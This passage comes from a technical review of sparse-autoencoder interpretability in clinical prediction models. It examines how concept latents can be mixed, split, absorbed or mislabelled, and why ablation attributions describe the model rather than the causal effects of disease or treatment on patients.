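The choice of replacement value can change which explanation method looks best. Yeo and colleagues replaced the measurements that each method rated most important and recorded how far the prediction moved. Replacing TI-SAE's top-rated measurements moved the prediction furthest in four of five networks when they used the patient's own nearest value for the same variable, which roughly approximates a conditional draw. TI-SAE ranked first in only one network when they used the median over all training patients, with a change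 of 0.099 compared with 0.098 for the next method.

### Do TI-SAE's concepts overlap?

Yeo and colleagues also measured how strongly the activations of different latents correlate across patients. The average absolute correlation was 0.125, and 1.4% of pairs exceeded 0.5. They conclude that the concepts are active in distinct contexts and don't duplicate one another.

If that percentage refers to the 479 latents that the selector picks for at least 1% of patients, it amounts to about 1,600 pairs, so the average latent is closely correlated with nearly seven others. Pairwise correlations can also miss overlap among several latents. A latent equal to the sum of four independent latents with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.5 with each, although the four together determine it completely. Two concepts can also be redundant for a prediction without being correlated. In the model that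 adds 4 when either or both concepts are present, kidney failure and dialysis could occur independently, and removing either one alone would still not change the prediction for a patient who had both.

For their second piece of evidence, Yeo and colleagues removed more and more of the 64 selected concepts. The change in the predicted probability grew with every step, and it grew faster when they removed the highest-ranked concepts first. The gap between the two orders was widest at 26 concepts and closed at 64, when all the concepts had been removed. They take this as confirmation that individual concepts make non-redundant contributions.

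The curves don't establish that. Suppose the 64 concepts are 32 pairs of perfect duplicates, and each pair contributes the same amount as long as one member remains. Every concept is then redundant, because removing it alone has no effect. If a ranking places duplicates next to each other, removing the top 26 concepts eliminates both members of 13 pairs, while removing 26 at random eliminates both members of about 5 pairs on average. As in the experiment, the ranked curve is higher, neither curve ever falls on average, and they meet when all 64 concepts are removed.

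The measured changes also include reconstruction error. Yeo and colleagues compare the network's original prediction with one rebuilt from the remaining concepts, so the change isn't zero even before they remove anything. This error affects both curves. To test for redundancy, they could remove each concept alone, then together with the concepts most correlated with it, and compare the joint effect with the sum of their individual effects.

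## What goes wrong when a concept is poorly separated or wrongly named

The calculations so far have assumed that each latent stands for exactly one clinical idea, which is often untrue in SAEs. A latent can respond to two ideas, one idea can spread over several latents, and a latent can stay inactive in patients who have the condition it is named after. Ablation still shows how removing a latent changes the model's output, but in these cases the result does not describe the idea the reader has in mind.

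### Mixing: one latent for two ideas

ExtraCare's latent 24 affects codes for high blood pressure (I10), unspecified anxiety (F41.9) and depression after schizophrenia (F20.4). Hu and colleagues take it to represent a real type of patient, because these conditions share risk factors and treatment.

Alternatively, the SAE may have failed to separate two unrelated concepts. I10 and F41.9 are so common in OCHIN (48.6% and 24.0% of patients) that about 12% of patients would have both even if the conditions were independent. An SAE with only 256 latents could free one up by using a single latent for both codes.

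The affected codes fit both readings, but the latent's activations could tell them apart:

| Diagnoses in the patient's history | If the latent represents the combination | If the latent mixes two ideas |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure only | Near zero | Active |
| Psychiatric diagnosis only | Near zero | Active |
| Both | Active | Most active |

ExtraCare's encoder makes it harder for a latent to respond only to a combination of two conditions. As written, the encoder has no bias term, so a latent is active whenever its direction has a positive dot product with the patient vector. If the vector for a patient with both conditions is the sum of the two conditions' vectors, that dot product can be positive only if it is positive for at least one of the conditions, so the latent would also be active for that condition alone. A latent could respond only to the combination if the transformer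 already represents the combination with its own direction.

A latent can cover several kinds of entry without being a failure. Sainsbury and colleagues describe one that responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol. These belong to three drug classes, but patients on ventilators often receive all of them for sedation, so the latent plausibly represents one treatment pattern.

True mixing distorts an ablation by removing something the patient doesn't have. In the toy network, high blood pressure has the direction (0, 1) and anxiety (0.87, −0.5). Suppose one latent covers both and has the direction (0.87, 0.5). For a patient with only high blood pressure, its activation is 0.5, so ablation subtracts (0.43, 0.25) from her vector. This lowers the dot product with the high blood pressure direction from 1 to 0.75, and the dot product with the anxiety direction from −0.5 to −0.75. Both fall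 by 0.25, so a head that reads these directions would lower its scores for both diagnoses, although she never had anxiety.

Mixing two conditions in one latent can also hide their effects. If a patient has both conditions, and one raises a logit by 1.0 while the other lowers it by 0.8, removing the latent lowers the logit by only 0.2.

### Splitting: one idea across several latents

Clinical concepts have no single correct level of detail. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes how ICD-10 nests every code in a category, a block of related categories and a chapter. An SAE could learn one latent for anxiety disorders, or one each for F41.1 and F41.9. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower latents in a larger one.

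Splitting an important concept across several latents makes it look like several minor ones. Suppose the 71-year-old's kidney failure contributes 0.45 to the logit for death, so removing all of it lowers her risk from 12% to 8%. If three latents share this contribution equally, removing any one of them lowers the risk only to 10.5%. Each latent also has a smaller activation, so ExtraCare's selection rule is less likely to include it in the top three.

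Joint ablation solves this only if the researcher knows which latents belong together. Correlated activations aren't always enough to tell. Latents for F41.1 and F41.9, for example, may rarely be active in the same patient, because a clinician usually picks one code or the other. Many concepts could therefore be split across TI-SAE's latents even though the average correlation between those latents is low.

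F41.9 appears under both stable and domain-sensitive latents. Hu and colleagues expect this, because the same diagnosis can be reliable evidence in one clinical context and reflect local coding habits in another. But the SAE may also have split one idea into arbitrary pieces. Or the latents may represent different things that all predict anxiety, since in a linear head any latent with a large enough weight for F41.9 will change the predicted probability of that code.

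Inconsistent code formatting may be another, more mundane cause. For 2012 to 2021, the table of most frequent codes in OCHIN lists F41.9 for 18.9% of patients and F419 for 12.2% as separate entries, although they are the same diagnosis with and without the dot. For 2022 and 2023, the target period, F419 is no longer among the top five. Unless a later processing step merged the two spellings, the network had to learn one diagnosis as two codes whose frequencies changed between source and target. A latent tied to one spelling could then look sensitive to the setting for reasons unrelated to psychiatry.

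### Absorption: a specific latent takes over a general one

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described a less visible failure. They found a latent in a language model that responded to words beginning with S but stayed inactive on "short". A separate latent for that word carried the information about its first letter instead. The examples where the general latent is active all look right, so they don't reveal the words it misses.

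The sparsity penalty encourages such gaps whenever one idea implies another. Diabetic kidney disease, for example, implies kidney disease. Suppose the network represents kidney disease with a direction g and the diabetic form with g + d, where g and d are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE can rebuild the vector of a patient with diabetic kidney disease in two ways:

- It activates one latent for g and another for d, each at 1. The activations sum to 2.
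- It activates a single latent whose direction is g + d, scaled to length 1. The activation is √2, or about 1.41.

Both versions rebuild the vector exactly. With γ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for two latents and 0.14 for one, so training favors the single latent. A TopK SAE has a similar incentive because it can keep only k latents active, and using one instead of two frees a place for another. The general latent then has to stay inactive for diabetic patients. An encoder with separate weights can do this by taking the dot product with g − d, which gives zero for g + d. ExtraCare's shared weights make that harder, so CAST is more prone to absorption than ExtraCare.

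Now suppose that the prediction head adds 1.5 to the logit for kidney disease and another 0.3 for the diabetic form.

| Patient | Logit drop without the "kidney disease" latent | Logit drop without the "diabetic kidney disease" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease without diabetes | 1.5 | 0 |
| Diabetic kidney disease | 0 | 1.8 |

For the diabetic patient, the ablation suggests that kidney disease in general did not contribute to the prediction, although it accounts for 1.5 of the 1.8. A clinician comparing the two patients would conclude that the model uses kidney disease for only one of them. To detect absorption, a researcher would have to look for patients whose records show kidney disease but whose kidney latent is inactive.

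### Merging: too few latents for correlated ideas

Small dictionaries have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging in *Feature Hedging* (2025). If an SAE has too few latents to represent every idea, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing part of one idea into the latent for another idea that often occurs with it.

Suppose an SAE has a latent for kidney failure but none for anemia, and 40% of patients with kidney failure also have anemia. Give the two conditions perpendicular directions of length 1. Whenever the latent is active, it adds the kidney failure direction plus β times the anemia direction. The average squared error for these patients is

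0.4(1 − β)² + 0.6β²

This is 0.40 if β is zero and reaches its minimum of 0.24 at β = 0.4. The best value of β is the share of kidney failure patients who also have anemia.

If the head raises a logit by 0.5 for kidney failure and by 1.5 for anemia, removing the latent lowers the logit by 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.1. This makes the effect of kidney failure look more than twice as large as it is, even in patients with normal blood counts. In this example, the latent is active in exactly the right patients, so checking when it is active wouldn't reveal the problem.

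A larger dictionary reduces merging but allows more splitting and absorption. Predictive accuracy is little help in choosing the size. When Mu and Chen varied CAST's dictionary from 4,096 to 16,384 latents, the AUC stayed between 0.851 and 0.858.

Yeo and colleagues add terms to TI-SAE's loss that penalize latents for having similar lists of variables or for spanning more than one clinical system, such as the kidneys or the circulation. This should reduce mixing across organs, but it could split a condition that affects several organs at once, such as sepsis, across several latents.

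### A latent for race that also responds to "incarceration"

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, studied a much higher-stakes example of a latent that might be mixed. They used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, Google's open language model, with SAEs of about 16,000 latents. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict from the latents whether a discharge note belonged to a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race. The most predictive latent, on its own, had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

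This latent responds strongly to "Black" and "African American". In the smaller model, it also responds to conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), and to mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds, altercations with police and cocaine. The larger model shows similar associations.

To test whether the latent influences answers, Ahsan and Wallace increased its activation while the model read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with latents for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 in the larger one. None of the models' written reasoning mentioned race as a factor.

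The size of these effects is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the method for choosing the steering strength favors strengths that produce many "yes" answers. Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength on 100 other summaries, using the share of "yes" answers divided by a measure of how unnatural the text had become.

Ahsan and Wallace describe the intervention as changing only the patient's race, but if the latent's direction also carries some of the meaning of "incarceration" or "gunshot wound", steering adds that too, and a model could reasonably associate violence with belligerence. Steering did convey race, since the smaller model identified the patient as Black in every answer and the larger one did so in 78% of answers. A direction shared by race and incarceration would be troubling in itself, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the increase comes from race alone. A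 cleaner test would compare answers to two copies of a note that differ only in the stated race, and Ahsan and Wallace create such pairs for their later clinical tasks.

They also set the latent to zero while the model generated fictional patients with a given condition, and compared this with prompting the model to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Share of Black patients at first | With the prompt | With the latent removed |
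|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removal worked better than the prompt in all three cases. Some of the change could have come from reconstruction error, because the model continued from a vector rebuilt by the SAE. Ahsan and Wallace found that intervening on the latents did not reliably reduce bias on more realistic tasks, such as assessing risk from patient notes. Their results better support using latents to find associations worth investigating than using them to correct a clinical model.

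### Would another training run find the same concepts?

SAE training starts from random weights, and many different dictionaries can rebuild the same vectors about equally well. Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs on their health-record network with three random seeds, and only 21% of latents were reproducible, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular). They recommend treating individual latents as illustrations. Their strongest single predictor of death, a latent for high troponin with a raised white cell count, makes clinical sense but might not reappear in another run.

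TI-SAE seems far more stable. Yeo and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.724 between the decoder weights of matched latents and a 77% overlap in their variables. These figures don't show that TI-SAE is more than three times as stable, because an average and a share above a threshold measure different things. With an average of 0.724, every pair would pass the 0.7 threshold if all had the same cosine, but only 21% would pass if those pairs had a cosine of 0.99 and the rest had 0.653.

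The SAEs also have different kinds of latents. A latent in the health-record SAE is a direction in a 384-dimensional space, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular. A TI-SAE latent combines a vector with a short list of variables whose weights can't be negative, so the cosine between two lists can't be below zero, and any overlap between them raises the score. Variable overlap is an even looser measure, because two latents can share creatinine and potassium but respond to different patterns in them.

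Dictionary size and training time also affect how many latents recur across runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that SAEs from different seeds overlap less when they have more latents or keep more of them active, and overlap more after longer training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter matching threshold of 0.9. In SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on about 200 million vectors, 19.8% of latents had a close match in another run. With 2,048 latents and half as much training, 30.7% did. When training reused a sample of only 12,288 vectors, fewer than 0.4% matched at either size.

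Low reproducibility doesn't make an individual ablation wrong, but it means the result depends on the dictionary used. If one run learns a single kidney failure latent and another splits it into three, ablating them one at a time for the same model and patient could give one drop of 4 percentage points in the first run and three drops of 1.5 in the second. Conclusions about the network as a whole may be more robust. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, found an average cosine of only about 0.35 between matched latents from different SAE seeds, while a measure of how localized the causal effects were stayed stable across retrained physics networks. That stability doesn't show how much the measure depends on the SAE's seed.

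### Names from the strongest examples

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite names each of CAST's latents from its ten strongest examples. It describes the concept, assigns it one of seven categories (such as "clinical" or "formatting artifact"), classifies whether it is related to death within 30 days, and generates five medical search terms. For diagnostic concepts, the model can select only from candidate codes returned by a search of the ICD-10 database, which prevents nonexistent codes, but it can still select the wrong code.

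Mu and Chen run the process three times for each latent. They suppress a latent during training only if all three runs classify it as an artifact of formatting or de-identification (the removal of names and dates) and as unrelated to mortality. Of the latents that at least one run classified as an artifact, only 44% to 51% pass this test.

Mu and Chen measure agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In one configuration, all three runs gave the same mortality label for 87.5% of latents. For each of the other latents, one of the three pairs of runs agreed, so the average agreement between two runs was 0.875 + 0.125/3 = 0.917. Because 79.2% of latents received the label "mortality-related", two runs would agree on 0.792² + 0.208² = 0.671 of latents by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.917 − 0.671) / (1 − 0.671), or about 0.75. Across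 configurations, it ranges from 0.71 to 0.75 for mortality labels and from 0.75 to 0.81 for artifact labels.

These figures show that the labels are consistent, not that they are correct. Suppose each run mislabels 10% of clinical latents as artifacts. If the errors are independent, all three runs will mislabel the same latent in only 0.1% of cases. But if misleading passages cause the errors, all three runs could be wrong together in nearly 10% of cases, because they see the same ten passages. Mu and Chen acknowledge that validation by clinicians would be a stronger test.

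The prompt may also influence the labels. The language model reads in it that the network predicts death within 30 days, and then judges whether a latent is related to mortality. It labels between 71% and 80% of latents as related, even though the SAEs were trained before the network learned to predict death. Under the prompt's instructions, it must also give medical search terms for latents that detect formatting, and the suggested source is the nearby text. The sample passage for one latent, described as "presence or absence of major surgical or invasive procedures", is the section heading "major surgical or invasive procedure:".

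Latent 6730 shows how a name can change a reader's conclusions. The main results list it as "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, with an average effect of +0.15 on the log-odds of death. An appendix describes it as new or worsening symptoms. The sample passage there lists a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads like standard advice on when to call a doctor. The appendix also gives the latent a second code, for a flare-up of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. A clinician who saw only the first name would think the model had found evidence of lung disease.

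A name also depends on which texts supply the examples. Ahsan and Wallace found that a Gemma-2 latent described in a public catalog as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" activated on heart valve replacements and tube changes in discharge notes. To rename latents, they gave a language model equal numbers of clinical passages that did and did not activate each one. They then scored each description by whether it could distinguish the two kinds of passage, including passages with weak activation. This test could expose an overly narrow name like "COPD exacerbation". It would still miss most cases of absorption, because a random passage that doesn't activate the latent seldom mentions the named condition.

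Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MedConcept*, name latents without using examples. They use a network that represents abdominal CT scans and text in the same space, and name each latent after the medical term whose vector is closest to its decoder direction. Some term is always closest, so every latent gets a name even if none fits. A language model then checked the names against the radiology reports. In one dataset, the report supported 30% to 35% of the 25 most active concepts for a typical scan. In the other, it supported fewer than 10%, and more than 80% were contradicted or unsupported. Haque and colleagues note that reports omit many findings, so an unsupported name isn't necessarily wrong. Checking the names against another patient's report would show how much of the support is specific to the scan.

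### Names from the predictions they are meant to explain

ExtraCare's way of naming latents, by the predictions that change without them, becomes circular when a latent is then offered as the reason for one of those predictions:

1. Removing latent 237 changes the probability of F41.1, generalized anxiety disorder.
2. The latent is therefore an anxiety concept.
3. The model predicts F41.1 partly because the anxiety concept is active.

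The third statement adds nothing to the first except the word "anxiety", which came from the prediction. No result could have contradicted it. If removing the latent had changed the probability of high blood pressure instead, the latent would have been called a high blood pressure concept. The same procedure would produce a fitting name for a random direction if removing it moved some code past the threshold.

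Suppose latent 237 responds to visits to a clinic that screens every patient for anxiety, so the head gives it a large weight for F41.1. Removing the latent lowers the predicted probability of F41.1 from 0.40 to 0.25. If researchers call it an "anxiety concept" because of this drop, the name is wrong, since the latent detects visits to the clinic and not signs of anxiety.

Repeating the ablation on other patients wouldn't help. The same codes would have the largest logit changes each time because the head's weights are fixed, so the repeated result would look like independent confirmation without being it.

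To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to name a latent from its inputs. They could find which past diagnoses activate latent 237 in one group of patients, name it on that basis, and then ablate it in another group. The ablation could then disprove the claim that an anxiety concept supports the prediction of F41.1. The name would probably still fit in many cases, because anxiety often persists and past codes predict future ones. Coherence among the affected codes is weak evidence about what a latent represents, because a head trained on related diagnoses tends to give them similar weights.

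### Concepts that ICD has no code for

Any name based on ICD codes also assumes that the network's categories resemble ICD's. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study of a network trained on MIMIC-IV hospital records, found that the two sets of categories differ. The network's latents were organized by how common things are, and some single latents appeared to match known clinical syndromes. The latents' activations also aligned with groups of ICD diagnoses held back for testing, so the two systems overlap. But a language model interpreted the latents, so some of the differences from ICD could come from its descriptions.

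ICD codes are an imperfect standard. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) cautions that they may be more detailed than latents can plausibly distinguish, and that the codes for a hospital stay often include entries copied from earlier visits or added for billing. The study therefore used only each note's primary diagnosis, grouped into 17 broad chapters. F41.1 and F41.9 count as the same concept at that level, so a latent is not penalized for failing to separate them.

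Using ICD chapters to test whether a latent is mixed creates the opposite problem for syndromes that cross chapters. Latent 24 affects codes from two chapters, circulatory and mental disorders, so it would count as mixed even if Hu and colleagues are right that it represents a real group of patients.

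## What an attribution says about causes, and what it does not

Suppose that a latent is correctly labelled "acute kidney failure" and that no other latent duplicates it. Removing it lowers the 71-year-old's predicted risk of death from 12% to 8%. Even in this ideal case, the result supports a causal claim only about the model. It roughly indicates how editing her record would change the prediction, but on its own it is no evidence of what would happen to her if her kidneys recovered.

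### Why ablation supports a claim about the model

Most of this research relies on the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a cause, which Mueller (2024) sets out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. An event E causally depends on C if E occurs when C does and would not have occurred without C. Doctors can rarely check the second condition, because a patient who took a drug can't also have gone without it. They have to compare her with other patients, who may differ from her in many ways.

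A researcher can run the same patient's data through a network twice, once with the latent and once without. Everything the network computes before that latent is identical in both runs, so no hidden difference between patients can explain the change in the output. Mueller therefore regards a network as a complete causal graph, in which researchers can inspect and alter every step from input to output.

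Ablation supports the claim that, for the 71-year-old, this latent's activation raises this network's prediction by 4 percentage points compared with setting it to zero. The claim might not hold for a retrained network, another patient, or a different replacement value, such as the average activation.

Saying that the network works out her risk by checking for kidney failure is a stronger claim, because it describes the algorithm the network uses. The theory of causal abstraction describes how to test such a claim. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) explains that the researcher proposes a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks that changing the variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

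Suppose the proposed algorithm flags a patient as high-risk if she has kidney failure and is over 70. The researcher can test it by copying the kidney latent's activation from one patient to another:

| Patient who receives the activation | Copied from a patient | Algorithm's answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 71, kidney failure | without kidney failure | No flag |
| Aged 80, healthy kidneys | with kidney failure | Flag |
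| Aged 40, healthy kidneys | with kidney failure | No flag |

The network's score is the share of swaps after which its answer matches the algorithm's, so a perfect match scores 1. Setting the latent to zero in one patient resembles only the swap in the top row. Full causal abstraction also requires an explanation to account for every part of the network, or to show that the parts it leaves out have no effect. An explanation based on an SAE leaves out the reconstruction error, which affects ExtraCare's predictions.

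### Causes that a single ablation misses

Lewis's definition can give the wrong answer when an effect has more than one sufficient cause. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so by Lewis's test neither throw caused it. Redundant latents create the same problem, as in the earlier model where either kidney failure or dialysis is enough to raise the risk.

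Mueller proposes testing in both directions, by removing a latent where it is active and adding it where it is not. In that model, adding kidney failure to a patient with neither condition raises her predicted probability of death from 0.047 to 0.731, an effect that removal missed.

Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Causes of the same effect in a network usually add up, so removing any one of them produces a measurable change. Single ablations may therefore understate a concept's role more often than they miss it entirely.

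His other objection is that causation doesn't always carry through a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but didn't survive because of the boulder. Effects in a network often fail to carry through a chain too. Suppose removing a creatinine latent at layer 8 of a model like CAST weakens a kidney failure latent at layer 11, and removing the kidney failure latent lowers the predicted risk. Removing the creatinine latent might still leave the risk unchanged, because it could also weaken another layer-11 latent that lowers the risk.

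A latent with no effect of its own on the output can still be part of how the network arrived at a concept. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. Earlier research had traced this ability to a latent for "the next item in a sequence", but had found nothing that produced the latent, because it kept only components that affected the final answer. Mueller instead searched for whatever affected that latent, and found a series of earlier latents for single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Similarly, a chart of effects on the predicted risk of death can list a kidney failure concept without showing the steps by which the model inferred it.

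### Many explanations for one network

Even a long series of successful interventions may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that equals 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

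The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. On average, each subnetwork allowed 535.8 different readings of its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms, searched the network for places that matched them, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

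The problem got worse in larger networks, with the median number of valid readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. ExtraCare predicts many diagnoses from the same latents, which might narrow down its explanations too, but results from logic gates are weak evidence for that. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

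The result of an individual ablation still holds. The 4 points are a fact about the network, but "the model reasoned from her kidney failure to her risk" is only one of the explanations that would fit them. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic response of accepting any explanation that correctly predicts how the model behaves and lets people control it. That standard is reasonable for a hospital that wants to know when its software will fail, but it doesn't entitle the hospital to describe one explanation as the model's actual reasoning.

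### Editing the record changes many latents

A model like ExtraCare computes all its latents from the patient's record, so deleting one entry usually changes several latents, whereas ablation changes only one. The table shows what could happen after deleting the code N17.9 from the 71-year-old's record.

| Latent | Weight | Activation before | Activation after | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
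| Acute kidney failure | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Electrolyte disorder | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.20 |
| Heart disease | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | +0.20 |

The kidney latent stays partly active because her record still has a code for dialysis. The heart disease latent becomes more active because its direction points partly against the kidney failure direction, as the directions in the toy network did. Altogether the logit falls by 0.30, and her predicted risk falls from 12% to 9.2%. Ablating the kidney latent instead removes its whole contribution of 0.45, which lowers the risk to 8%.

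"Changing the record" can mean deleting a single code or rewriting the whole record as if her kidneys had never failed, with normal creatinine, no dialysis and no visit from a kidney specialist. Ablation does neither. For a model that reads diagnosis codes, the direct way to test the claim about the record is to delete the code and run the model again, which doesn't require an SAE.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect* (Goyal, Shalit and Kim, 2019) defines the causal concept effect as the average difference in a classifier's output between inputs produced with a concept and inputs produced without it, while the rest of the process that produces them stays the same. Measuring this effect in free text would take thousands of realistic rewritten notes. CausaLM, a method Feder and colleagues published in 2021, avoids the rewriting by training a second copy of the language model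 to remove the concept from its representations.

### Making a model forget chest pain

Romanus, Jordan and Shetty (2025), in *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making*, applied CausaLM to chest pain. They used DDXPlus, a large dataset of simulated patients, and turned each patient's symptoms into text. They then trained the language model BERT on its two ordinary tasks, filling in missing words and judging whether one sentence follows another, while also training it to detect whether the text mentioned chest pain. For the detection task, they reversed the training signal so that the model's internal vectors would lose whatever information revealed chest pain. They then froze this network and trained a new layer on top to assign probabilities to 49 diseases.

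The estimated effect of chest pain is the difference between the average predictions of an ordinary network and those of the network trained to forget:

effect = average of f(φ(X)) − average of f(φ′(X))

Here X is a patient's text, φ and φ′ turn it into a vector in the ordinary and the forgetful network, and f turns the vector into disease probabilities. For comparison, Romanus and colleagues also computed a plain correlational measure, the average prediction for patients with chest pain minus the average for patients without it. The results for 15,000 test patients were quite different:

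| Disease | Effect from forgetting | Difference between patients with and without chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 0.271 | 0.082 |
| A type of rapid heartbeat (PSVT) | 0.134 | 0.079 |

There are two reasons to doubt the effect from forgetting, which Romanus and colleagues consider the more robust causal measure. First, the forgetting was at best incomplete. The loss on the chest pain task fell from 0.627 to 0.53 during training, which means the network got somewhat better at detecting chest pain, though they took the small change as a sign that it hadn't learned to do so. Second, the network may also have lost information about other symptoms. CausaLM lets researchers name a control concept that the network must retain, such as another symptom that often accompanies chest pain, but they left this out for simplicity.

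The published effects must be absolute differences, as in ExtraCare, so they don't show whether chest pain makes bronchitis more or less likely. Signed differences would add up to zero over all 49 diseases, because each network's probabilities add up to 1. But the smallest effect listed is 0.0001, and the five largest alone add up to 0.80. If the formula is right, one of the two networks also gave bronchitis an average probability of at least 27% across all the test patients. That is high for one of 49 diseases, and it suggests that the two networks differ in more than the information they encode about chest pain.

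In their discussion, Romanus and colleagues suggest that the method might reveal unknown links between symptoms and diseases, giving "new insights into diseases". That suggestion moves from a claim about the model to a claim about patients. The problem is especially clear with DDXPlus, whose patients are simulated. Any link there between chest pain and a disease comes from the rules that generated the patients, so a model trained on them could only rediscover those rules or get them wrong.

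### A code that predicts death without causing it

Real hospital records are limited in a different way, because they show what happened to patients under the care their doctors chose, and doctors choose care according to how ill a patient is.

Suppose 20% of patients are severely ill. Half of these die, compared with 5% of the others. A palliative-care code appears in the records of 80% of the severely ill patients and 5% of the others, and palliative care itself has no effect on whether anyone dies. Among 1,000 patients, the numbers are:

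| | With the code | Deaths | Without the code | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Not severely ill | 40 | 2 | 760 | 38 |
| All patients | 200 | 82 | 800 | 58 |

The best possible model that uses only the code predicts a risk of 82/200 = 0.41 when the code is present and 58/800 = 0.07 when it is absent. Removing the code's concept therefore lowers the prediction by 0.34.

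The attribution is exactly right about the model. It is also right about the record, because the code is the only input and deleting it has the same effect. But withdrawing palliative care would not save any of these patients, because at each level of illness in the table, the death rate is the same with and without the code. The model learned that the code is a sign of severe illness, which is true and useful for prediction.

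More data wouldn't show whether these concepts cause disease, since a million patients would give the same 0.41 and 0.07. A better SAE or a more careful choice of replacement value wouldn't show this either, because the ablation already measures the model accurately.

The attribution can even have the opposite sign to the treatment's effect. Suppose palliative care lowered every recipient's risk of death by a tenth. The death rate among patients with the code would then be 0.37 instead of 0.41, and removing the concept would still lower the prediction by 0.30. A reader who took this drop as the effect of the care would wrongly conclude that a helpful treatment raised the risk of death.

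The size of the attribution also depends on what other information the model has. If the record stated exactly who was severely ill, a perfect predictor would not use the code, and ablating the code's concept would give an attribution of zero. If the record instead showed an abnormal blood test in 90% of severely ill patients and 10% of the others, and the result depended on the code only through severity, the best predictor would use both the test and the code. Removing the code's concept would then lower the prediction by an average of 0.25 for patients who have the code. The attribution is 0.34, 0.25 or 0 depending on the information available, while the true effect of the care is zero in all three cases.

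The claim about the record matters because a change in record-keeping can make the model's predictions wrong. If the hospital started adding the code to every patient's record, the model would predict a risk of 0.41 for everyone, nearly triple the current average of 0.14, even though no more patients would die. An attribution of 0.34 is a good warning of that weakness.

### CAST's strongest concepts

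The palliative-care latent in CAST is a real counterpart to this example. Its average effect on the log-odds of death is +0.18, while the code in the example changes the log-odds by 2.18, about twelve times as much. The numbers aren't directly comparable, but one likely reason for the gap is that CAST uses the whole discharge note, which contains many other signs of severe illness.

The choice of patients may also have reduced the effect. Mu and Chen use a dataset that excludes patients who went from hospital to a hospice. This removes many of the palliative patients closest to death, so the remaining ones are unusual. The sample passage for the latent mentions a second round of palliative chemotherapy, which treats cancer that doctors don't expect to cure, so the latent could partly be a sign of advanced cancer.

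The strongest concept in the other direction is walking independently, at −0.29. Its sample passage is the line "activity status: ambulatory - independent". A patient who can walk unaided is less ill than one who can't, so the line predicts survival even if walking has no effect on survival. The −0.29 is therefore not evidence that helping patients to walk would prolong their lives, though it might well do so. Adding the same line to a bedridden patient's note would presumably lower her predicted risk too.

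Mu and Chen tried three kinds of SAE and found concepts related to mobility among the strongest negative ones with each. They suggest that the analysis captures stable and clinically meaningful signals. The agreement is good evidence that the models rely on mobility, but it is not evidence about the effect of walking, because all the models learned from the same patients and so would share any confounding.

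Other entries are hard to read as causes at all. In the models that use a TopK SAE, a latent for anxiety averages +0.13 and one for clinical improvement averages +0.09, while acute kidney failure averages only +0.02. If these values measured effects on the risk of death, anxiety would be more than six times as dangerous as kidney failure, and clinical improvement would also raise the risk. The values describe the model's behavior, and they are odd enough to deserve a closer look.

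### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known clinical example comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which looks back at a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, to help decide who needed a hospital bed. One of the models learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. These patients did die less often than others, because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well.

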